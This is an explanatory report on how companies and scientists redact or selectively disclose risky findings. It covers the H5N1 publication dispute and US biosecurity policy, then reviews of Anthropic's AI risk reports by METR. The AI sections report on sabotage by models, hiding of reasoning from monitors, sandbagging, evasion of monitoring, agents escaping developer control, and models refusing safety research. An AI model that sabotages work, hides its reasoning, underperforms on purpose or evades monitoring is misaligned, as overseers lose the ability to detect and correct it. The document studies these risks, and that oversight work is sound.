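A company may also be silent because it never did the test. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unravelling fails when readers don't know how much evidence a company holds and the company cannot prove that it has none. A company with a poor result can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no result. In the example with quality between 0 and 1 and free disclosure, if buyers think there is a 90% chance that a company has tested its product, they value a silent company at about 0.24. If they think the chance is 50%, they value it at about 0.41.

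A visible redaction shows that the company withheld information, so the company can't claim it had nothing to report. It can still make that claim if it publishes only an excerpt or a summary. A company that wants to hide a bad result therefore has reason to omit it from the document rather than redact it.

A company can also choose not to run a test. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) cites a 1985 model by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite in which the seller chooses whether to become informed. Requiring companies to publish every result could discourage some from running tests that might go badly. Medicines regulators limit this problem by requiring certain studies before approval.

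### Choices made before any redaction

A company can publish a file in full and still mislead readers by choosing which of several analyses to include. Chou, Huynh and colleagues studied this in *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), using models that predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will be arrested again. For each of four datasets, they trained more than 2,000 models with different but defensible settings. They kept those whose error was within 1% of a reference model's, then looked for one that reversed the decision about a particular person.

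They found such a model for 12.8% of applicants in a home-loan dataset and 38.4% of defendants in a criminal-justice dataset. Requiring the models to do well on several measures lowered these figures to 9.3% and 22.9%. The same method could change a scientific estimate. The estimated share of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California due to climate change was 32% in the reference model, but ranged from −11% to 48% in models that were about as accurate.

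An auditor with the chosen model's code and training data could rerun everything and get the published answer, but would not see the rejected models. Chou and colleagues conclude that pre-registration, where the company commits to its plan before starting, would expose the search if auditors also had the code and data. They reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, and 11 court rulings, and found no setting that required pre-registration, though they point to drug trials as a precedent. Their experiments used fairly small predictive models, so the percentages don't carry over to safety tests of large AI systems. But a developer that tests many versions of a model, or many ways of prompting it, could similarly report the most flattering result.

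*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, asks developers whether they ran a test on earlier versions of a model without reporting it. It also suggests a way to pre-register a confidential test plan. Before testing, the developer publishes a hash, a short code computed from the text of the plan. Nobody can work out the plan from the code, but a trusted reader who later receives the plan can recompute the code to confirm that the developer has not changed the text. The developer would also have to publish a complete list of its hashes. Otherwise it could register ten plans and show the trusted reader only the one that worked.

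## What happens when the withheld details are dangerous rather than valuable?

Scientists sometimes leave details out of a publication because the details could help someone cause mass harm. In the best-known attempt, a US advisory board asked two journals in December 2011 to publish two papers on H5N1 bird flu with their conclusions but without their methods. The board withdrew the request less than four months later, when nobody had yet found a workable way to give the full text to the scientists who needed it.

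### The request to redact

H5N1 rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it has killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

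The US government, which had funded the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The board advises on legitimate research that someone could misuse. It had no legal power to stop or change the papers (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). All 23 members voted for redaction (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). The board had never recommended redaction before, and in 2005 it had supported open publication of papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus.

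Fouchier's team disagreed with the advice but sent *Science* a revised version, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service on infectious diseases.

The board wanted to remove the details that would let someone repeat the work. But scientists often check an experiment by repeating it, so the redaction would also have removed much of what they needed to review the work.

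### The plan for selected readers

The journals agreed on the condition that the full details would still reach the people who needed them. *Science* asked the government for a "written, transparent plan" covering "all those responsible scientists who request it". The government said it was working on secure access for people with a legitimate need, in a statement reprinted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *H5N1 transmissable research key documents at 1 Jan 2012* (2012).

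Someone then had to decide who counted as responsible. Some of the laboratories with the most urgent need were in countries where H5N1 was circulating, so an American agency would have had to vet foreign scientists and officials. The virologist Vincent Racaniello objected that little-known scientists with a fresh view often do the best experiments (Zimmer 2011, *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*), and no agency can list those people in advance.

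Giving more people access to the file makes a leak more likely. Suppose each reader independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, through carelessness, theft or intent. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with 50 readers and about 63% with 1,000.

American policy also had no category for a partly secret paper. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018), by two former board members, explains that a 1985 presidential directive allowed the government only to classify fundamental research or leave it open. Classification was impractical because both teams had worked in unclassified laboratories, and the United States could not classify Dutch research at all. The Dutch government tried to apply export controls to Fouchier's work, a method that critics consider unsuitable for biology.

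When the board asked about the access plan in March 2012, officials said they were still looking for a mechanism. Board member Ken Berns later told Holtcamp that there was no good international way to pass on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". In November, the board's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (NSABB, 2012) still described the choice as one between open publication and severe restriction. Because officials had started only after both papers were finished, their failure doesn't prove that such a scheme is impossible, but it does suggest that one has to exist before anyone needs it.

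### The reversal

In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization (WHO) and called for full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, adding new data and clarifications. The board reviewed the new versions on 29 and 30 March, after a classified briefing on the security risks. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

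According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term. They also thought the details could help health agencies monitor wild viruses and choose vaccine strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper still contained information that someone could use directly to cause harm.

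Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the US health secretary accepted the recommendations on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later that year.

The board's official reasons were that the papers were less dangerous and more useful than they had first seemed. Berns said the lack of an access scheme also mattered, but we can't tell from the votes how much it influenced each member. Redaction may still have been the right advice for the original papers if new evidence changed the members' minds, but any who dropped it because it was unworkable accepted a risk they would have preferred to avoid. Both the majority and the dissenters still said there was a critical need for controlled access.

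### Whether the conclusions were enough

Asia Research News' *The NSABB explains its recommendations for influenza papers* summarises the board's original argument that publishing the basic result would alert the world to the threat, and that leaving out the methods would keep most of the benefit while reducing the risk. A health minister deciding whether to stockpile vaccine needs to know that the virus could become a pandemic threat, but not how a laboratory showed it.

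By contrast, staff at a laboratory that monitors bird flu would want to know which genetic changes to look for in field samples, and the redaction would have hidden them. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, argued that public health depended on full details reaching researchers. The WHO had warned that the research could undermine a 2011 agreement on sharing flu viruses and vaccines. Countries that supply samples might well object if another government kept the resulting findings from them.

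The dissenters in March doubted that monitoring would benefit much. Wild viruses might not evolve as the laboratory viruses had, so looking for the same changes could distract from more important ones. They also thought existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. The disagreement was therefore largely about the abilities of monitoring laboratories in 2012, which can improve.

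Other critics doubted that the details would stay secret. Fouchier had presented the work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board reviewed it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that a public argument over what to hide can also backfire by telling potential attackers which research experts consider most dangerous.

### A redaction that went ahead

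In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. The journal left out the toxin's genetic sequence at the researchers' request and planned to keep it confidential until someone had developed an antidote.

Without the sequence, other scientists could not verify the finding or start work on an antidote. The alarming claim therefore went uncorrected until other laboratories received samples of the bacterium and found that existing antitoxins did work.

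The decision may still have been reasonable, because the researchers and editors thought they were dealing with an untreatable poison. But if they had been right, secrecy would have slowed the search for a treatment when people needed it most. Sharing the material with a few specialist laboratories settled the question, so selective access can work when the task is narrow and few people can do it. Journals could arrange such a check before publishing a redacted claim.

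### From journals to funders

After the H5N1 dispute, the US government focused on reviewing risky research before it began. Under a policy issued in March 2012, federal agencies had to look for dangerous projects involving 15 pathogens and toxins. If researchers could not reduce the risk enough, the agency could ask them to redact their publications, classify the work, or refuse to fund it.

The health department's 2013 rules for similar H5N1 research went further. The department would fund a project only if it expected the researchers to share the results broadly, so a project whose main findings would have to stay secret should not receive money. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist who thought neither H5N1 study should have taken place, had argued for government control at this earlier stage.

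The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier rules in July 2026. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that makes a biological agent more harmful and could seriously damage society. An independent panel must review projects that might fall into that category.

The policy covers publication only briefly. A project's safety plan can require researchers to inform a journal before submitting a paper. If the journal asks, they must describe their precautions and any conditions the funder placed on sharing information. The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review, but it doesn't set up a secure archive or a way to choose readers.

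NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from 28 July, said that projects the agency had flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH's own requirements were in place. The policy gives funding agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, although another passage gives departments until mid-January 2027. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy does not yet cover privately funded research. It also reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the broad definitions could block work needed against future outbreaks.

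Much therefore still depends on journals, and few were prepared in 2012. Holtcamp describes a survey in which 7.7% of the 155 life-science journals that replied had a written policy on research that someone could misuse. Authors can also avoid journals by posting a preprint, a version that has not been peer reviewed. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, from August 2026, recommends both criteria for redaction and secure platforms with several levels of access, much as the board had asked in 2012.

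### Who is harmed by release

When a regulator publishes a trade secret, it mainly harms the owner, and money can often make up for the loss. Compensation was the remedy left to Monsanto. But if a journal publishes instructions for making a dangerous virus, the victims could be millions of people who had nothing to do with the research, and nobody could compensate them adequately.

Drug companies usually want to withhold details, but scientists usually want to publish because their careers depend on it, so in the H5N1 dispute the pressure for secrecy came from outside the research teams. A scientist who gives up a publication for safety reasons is therefore fairly believable. A company that calls a commercially valuable detail dangerous deserves less trust, because it gains from secrecy even if the danger is small.

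### Whether the secret loses its sensitivity

Many commercial secrets have a natural end, such as the day a planned trial appears on a public registry. A manufacturing process can stay valuable for much longer, but it usually becomes less valuable as competitors develop alternatives.

A dangerous detail can become more or less sensitive over time. A good vaccine or antidote reduces the harm an attacker could do, and the NSABB suggested delaying some findings until such defences were widely available. But cheaper laboratory techniques can enable many more people to use an old result, as Lewis and colleagues warn. It therefore makes more sense to review the decision when defences or techniques change than to set a fixed release date. It also makes sense to give the details early to the people developing the defences.

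### Who can judge the claim

It is useful to check whether dangerous information is already public, as EMA does for claims of commercial confidentiality, because hiding what anyone can find does little good. The reviewer also needs to understand the science and what potential attackers can do, and some of that knowledge is classified. When an Australian team published worrying research on mousepox, a relative of smallpox, in 2001, neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to government intelligence on smallpox.

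NSABB members had security clearances and heard the same briefing, but they split 12 to 6 on Fouchier's paper. The board called such assessments "informed but subjective judgments". Outsiders could not check the classified part, but they could read the vote and the dissenters' reasons. EMA publishes less than that about individual commercial redactions.

### Whether a ban on reuse can replace secrecy

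Data exclusivity works because a competitor needs a regulator's approval, so it would not stop a terrorist, who needs no approval. Biological weapons are already illegal, and punishing an attacker afterwards would not undo the harm.

Governments can instead restrict the materials an attacker would need. US rules limit access to listed pathogens and toxins, so someone who has read a method may still be unable to use it. This protection is incomplete because, as Imperiale and Casadevall note, a determined person could obtain the listed agents from nature. A published genetic sequence can also make a toxin easier to obtain, which is why the 2013 sequence was withheld. Confidentiality agreements can bind selected readers, but they only work if no one else can see the text.

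## How do AI developers redact their own risk reports?

Anthropic redacts its risk reports because some details could help people misuse AI and others could help its competitors. The first reason resembles the case for redacting the H5N1 papers, and the second is drug companies' usual reason. Anthropic decides what to remove, and no regulator rules on its redactions the way EMA does for medicines. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that tests AI models, has read several of the private versions and published its opinion of them, so outsiders know more about redaction at Anthropic than at other developers.

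### The 2025 pilot report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that writes software could plant a hidden flaw for a future model to exploit. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible.

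METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared. METR received redacted and unredacted versions of the report, and a draft critique by an Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's safety claims. It also saw sample data from Anthropic's behavioural tests and the internal evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 was still below a threshold for autonomous ability. Anthropic answered further questions in writing and in calls.

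Anthropic's redactions were fairly small. They covered how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal too much commercially valuable information without a "commensurate public benefit". The second reason requires weighing the company's interest against the public's, and the company itself makes that judgment.

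Anthropic asked METR to comment on the result, and METR considered four points:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the published reasons
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any hidden passage mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report.

METR thought the redactions were reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred. Readers could not have checked this themselves, because they can see only the redactions that a company chooses to mark.

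A few of the redactions did matter to METR's conclusions. The most important concerned "effective compute", an estimate of how much computing power a company would have needed to get the same performance from a fixed set of training methods. If a company uses three times as much computing power as before, and its new methods get twice as much out of each unit, its effective compute has risen sixfold. A reviewer wants that figure because a modest increase makes a sudden jump in ability less likely. But a competitor that can guess the company's hardware budget could divide six by three and work out how much the new methods had improved. The figure is therefore both useful for review and commercially valuable, like the limits in Moderna's list of tests.

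METR recommended that Anthropic at least summarise this material. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had shared an estimate of the increase with METR. It did not publish the estimate itself, and METR thought that decision was appropriate. The public had to rely on METR's judgement, although METR could not directly verify the estimate and had to trust Anthropic.

The review also uncovered a mistake unrelated to redaction. Companies watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put only negligible pressure on this reasoning, a claim that an outside reader would have had no reason to question. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might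 not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It later published information on the subject in another model's system card.

### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

Early in 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed a version from 11 February and a revised one from 3 March. It published both reviews and recommended the first, because it dealt with the report as Anthropic had originally written it. For the pilot, METR had published only its final review, which raised 12 issues. An earlier draft had raised 23, and the number fell partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in between. With both reviews public, readers can see how good Anthropic's argument was before an outsider corrected it.

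The public version of the Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that four of the footnotes cited "intellectual property protection". One of these four redacted passages contained no intellectual property, though METR agreed it was commercially sensitive. The fifth footnote cited "public safety reasons", but METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons".

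METR concluded that releasing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside. EMA can refuse a redaction that goes too far, but METR could only record its opinion.

The five passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. Other private information had more. Anthropic answered over two dozen of METR's questions, and some of the answers appeared nowhere in the risk report, even as a black box. METR explained in its review how several of them had changed its mind:

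| Subject | What METR learned privately | Effect on METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Whether training tasks reward a model for seeking power | More results from an automated scan of the tasks, which had failed on 4% of them, and a basic human check of the rest | It downgraded a significant objection to a minor one |
| Why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research | The cause of the change | It dropped a minor objection |
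| How well Opus 4.6 can complete a suspicious side task unnoticed | The test had flaws, and the model probably performed worse than Anthropic had reported | It worried slightly less about the model and slightly more about errors in Anthropic's other experiments |
| Whether Opus 4.6 resembles Opus 4.5 closely enough to share its good record | How much the scale and the training had changed | It doubted that the older model's behaviour was strong evidence about the newer one |

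Some of this information would have helped Anthropic's case, so the company was not simply hiding bad news. It may have left things out because they seemed too detailed, or because nobody had thought of the question before METR asked it. METR did not review whether each piece belonged in the report. Its favourable verdict on the redactions therefore covers five marked passages but not the unmarked omissions, which affected its views more.

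METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

### A section with nothing blacked out

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered a wider range of dangers. In one section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that AI systems could take over the work of improving AI, or another dangerous technology, and advance it faster than people can keep it safe.

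In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found no specific redactions in that section. But the review relied on evidence the public didn't have, including additional material from Anthropic and information METR had retained from an earlier review.

The section's main weakness was its thin published evidence. Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees about how they used the model and what it could do. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which an outsider could hardly have caught without seeing the individual responses.

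METR (2026) would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had shown the model's limits and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. Much of that evidence was public. A reader who judged by the redactions would have trusted this section more than the sabotage report, although METR considered this section's evidence inadequate and had found the sabotage report's evidence broadly sufficient.

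METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. That possibility became central to the next report.

### Withheld examples in the August report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the 186-page document disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Until then, outsiders could not have known there was a more capable model to ask about.

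The introduction to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "redaction scope and transparency" among the areas where the company had changed its safety framework since the previous report. Anthropic can therefore revise its own redaction rules between reports.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version. Misalignment is the problem of models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

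Some examples that appeared only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples. An account of how monitoring failed could help a person, or conceivably a model, evade it, much as the H5N1 methods could have helped an attacker. The public report also has a section on the monitoring system's limitations. But when a company removes unfavourable examples and keeps favourable evidence, readers will tend to be too optimistic, even if every remaining sentence is true.

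METR's statement partly corrects this without revealing anything an attacker could use. Readers learn that the hidden examples should lower their confidence in the monitoring, but not by how much. A developer could publish the same kind of statement itself by writing that the examples it withheld are, on the whole, less reassuring than the ones it showed.

This review became public on 20 October, more than nine weeks after the risk report, so people who read the report when it came out in August had no warning about the examples. The pilot report, by contrast, linked to METR's review.

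### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August report also covered automated research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its work. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

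METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators from the private figures. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was true if the central estimate was right, but readers could learn little from it about what Anthropic believed, because "less than two" describes 1.2 and 1.5 as well as 1.97. A reader who knew only that the speed-up was significant and below two might reasonably have guessed 1.5, the middle of the range. At that rate, a year's research takes eight months. At 1.97, it takes about six months and three days, almost the same as the six months it would take at exactly two.

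The public sentence also left out Anthropic's doubt. Someone who reads that a company has "not yet" reached a level will usually assume that the company is fairly sure, even though there may be a substantial chance that it has. Suppose the best estimate is 1.97, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that the true figure exceeds two is then about 46%. If Anthropic's suspicion that the estimate was too high justified lowering it to 1.77, the chance would still be about 22%. These error sizes are invented for illustration.

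Redactions matter most near a threshold. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both versions of the risk report compared the speed-up with a factor of two, so that number seems to have mattered to the decision. If so, the most useful thing Anthropic could have told the public was how close it thought the speed-up was to two and how unsure it was.

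Anthropic's wording is partly defensible. If the company believed that the estimate was probably too high, "not yet by a factor of 2" was its honest best guess, and "roughly two" might have led some readers to think it had reached two. A precise figure could also encourage competitors to speed up their own research, as in Ding's model of safety warnings. But "just under two, and possibly above it" would have avoided the first problem, and it probably wouldn't have helped a competitor much more than the published sentence did, since it doesn't reveal how Anthropic achieved the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks later, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

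On the day of publication, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) accurately relayed the public report's statement that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's comparison of the public and private versions came out 12 weeks later, on 5 November.

### Visible redactions and unmarked omissions

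A visible redaction shows readers where something is missing, and a footnote can give the general reason. Readers cannot ask about or allow for an omission that isn't marked. If Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research "by a factor of [redacted]", readers would have learned less than they did from the actual sentence, but they would have known that a number had been withheld.

Visible redactions vary in how much they reveal. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 report shows one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", without its title. The public version of that appendix takes up less than a page, so readers can't tell how long the original was. The sections before and after it describe security measures, which may indicate its subject. Even so, a journalist or legislator could ask Anthropic about the appendix, and METR or another trusted reader could say whether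 it mattered.

A developer can replace a confidential passage with a summary instead of blacking it out. When Anthropic sent METR the draft of its pilot report, it included replacement text as well as proposed redactions. Replacement text can be more informative than a blacked-out passage, and a company should often prefer it. But unless the company labels it, readers will take it for the original.

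Unmarked omissions are a bigger problem in AI than in medicine because nobody has specified what a risk report must contain. Regulators decided what goes into each module of a drug dossier, so a reviewer who finds no cancer study knows to ask for one or ask why it is missing. An AI developer largely designs its own report. If a test is absent, the developer may have left it out, never run it, or run it on another model.

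Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing alarming facts about itself in August that it had no obligation to disclose. He found the report moderately reassuring, but only if Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers cannot settle that doubt from the report alone, because a complete report and a carefully trimmed one can look the same.

METR's partial answer is what it calls an assurance checklist. It lists assumptions that METR needs for its analysis and asks the developer to confirm or deny each one. Among those it sent Anthropic for the pilot were:

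- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability before testing.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests, at any point during training.
- METR's access to the model was good enough to get about the same performance from it as Anthropic could.
- Anthropic's researchers knew of nothing else essential to judging the model's most dangerous abilities that METR had not seen.

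The last item has the company confirm in writing that nothing essential is missing, which makes leaving out a bad result closer to lying. After confirming this, the company can't as easily say later that it didn't think the result was important, so it is more likely to look through its own records before it answers. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew better could object. It then tried to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published the review. That interview turned up no substantial inconsistency.

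The public benefited only indirectly. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, or even say which assumptions the company had confirmed.

A company that marks its redactions may also look more secretive than one that omits material without saying so, which gives developers a reason not to mark them. Counting marked redactions is therefore a poor way to compare developers. The count is more useful when a trusted reader has also seen the redacted material. For example, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate assessment from November, the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative.

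### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI publishes system cards with its main models. Google DeepMind publishes similar documents called model cards, along with reports assessing its models against its safety framework. Meta has also published a safety framework. The companies write these documents for the public, so they normally have no blacked-out passages. Readers usually can't tell whether a longer internal version exists or what it contains.

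METR has had some access to private information at all three companies. OpenAI answered an assurance checklist before it released GPT-5 in 2025, much like the one METR later sent to Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities were not misleading.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to comparing all four developers. In this pilot exercise, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating outside their developers' control. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved the non-public evidence that could appear in the public report.

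METR declared that the four companies had redacted nothing important to its report's conclusions beyond what the public version noted. That gives readers the same assurance about each company, which they cannot get from the companies' own documents. But the statement can't be used to rank the companies by how much they withheld, because it would fit both a company that withheld a lot of unimportant material and one that withheld nothing. It also applies only to METR's report, and doesn't show whether a system card from OpenAI or a model card from Google leaves out something that matters.

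No outside reviewer seems to have published a comparison of the private and public versions of a risk document from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The figure of 1.97 became public because Anthropic let METR read the private text and publish what it found. The public cannot tell whether the other three companies summarise their internal estimates more or less faithfully than Anthropic did in August.

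## Who decides what outside evaluators of AI may publish?

An outside evaluator usually reaches its own conclusions about an AI developer, but the developer decides which of its confidential facts the evaluator may publish. The two sides settle the details in private agreements. In autumn 2026 some of these terms became public, and METR then published an assessment of Anthropic without most of the evidence that had persuaded METR.

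The developer picks an evaluator and lets it see confidential material, such as test results for unreleased models. The evaluator drafts a report. The developer then marks the passages it wants removed, and the evaluator publishes the rest. No third party reviews these requests, whereas EMA reviews those made by drug companies.

### METR's terms and Anthropic's terms

METR's current terms, which it explained on 14 October 2026, allow it to disclose whether a developer used its right to redact and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company could redact any information that was not already public.

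An evaluator's right to disclose that a report was redacted helps readers tell it from a complete one. The right to say whether a finding depended on the redacted material is more useful. Suppose METR concludes that a developer's monitoring is weak, and the developer removes the only example. METR can still publish its conclusion and warn that it rests on evidence readers can't see, though neither right lets it publish the example.

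A finding can also be hard to separate from the confidential information behind it. METR's figure of 1.97 for the speed-up at Anthropic was a finding, but METR had calculated it from a private report. Anthropic could arguably have removed the figure as non-public information, but it chose not to.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published the day after METR's statement, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not share everything relevant to safety with the public, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It would instead show this material to evaluators, who would share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with everyone else.

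METR's team has six members, and Anthropic gave them equipment and office space. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. But Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If METR could not state a finding without revealing a secret, a redaction would have almost the same effect as a veto.

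Anthropic also chooses its evaluators. It wants independent experts who understand how tests of AI models can go wrong, and independence rules out owning shares in the company. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and it has had early talks with others.

### What the companies wanted in private

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published by Reuters on 13 October 2026, cites two people familiar with the private talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they were concerned that findings could reveal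 trade secrets.

The companies also worried that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to competitors. One of the people described two measures under discussion. A developer's employees could watch the evaluators work, and evaluators could be barred from working at two developers at the same time.

Both measures would make leaks less likely, but they could also make the reviews worse. An employee who doubts the company's official account will probably say less to an evaluator if a colleague is watching. And evaluators who can't work at two developers at once will find it harder to compare the two companies.

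A third person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that information relevant to a model's risk can also be what the companies consider crucial intellectual property. This leads to arguments and redactions. METR had already run into this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report, where the growth in effective compute mattered to both reviewers and competitors.

The companies' public promises could still be compatible with these requests, because a developer can remove only the facts behind an evaluator's conclusions and leave the conclusions alone. Anthropic did roughly this in November.

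### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data.

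METR's access was better than it had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa notes that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. It therefore relied on Anthropic's records and what employees told it.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In its summary of the finding, AP (2026) said Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

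The published evidence relies heavily on one measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the index to combine many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. If it had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, for example, the acceleration would be 1.9.

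| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using public and private evidence | About 2 |

The confidence interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models or its assumption about task difficulty. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

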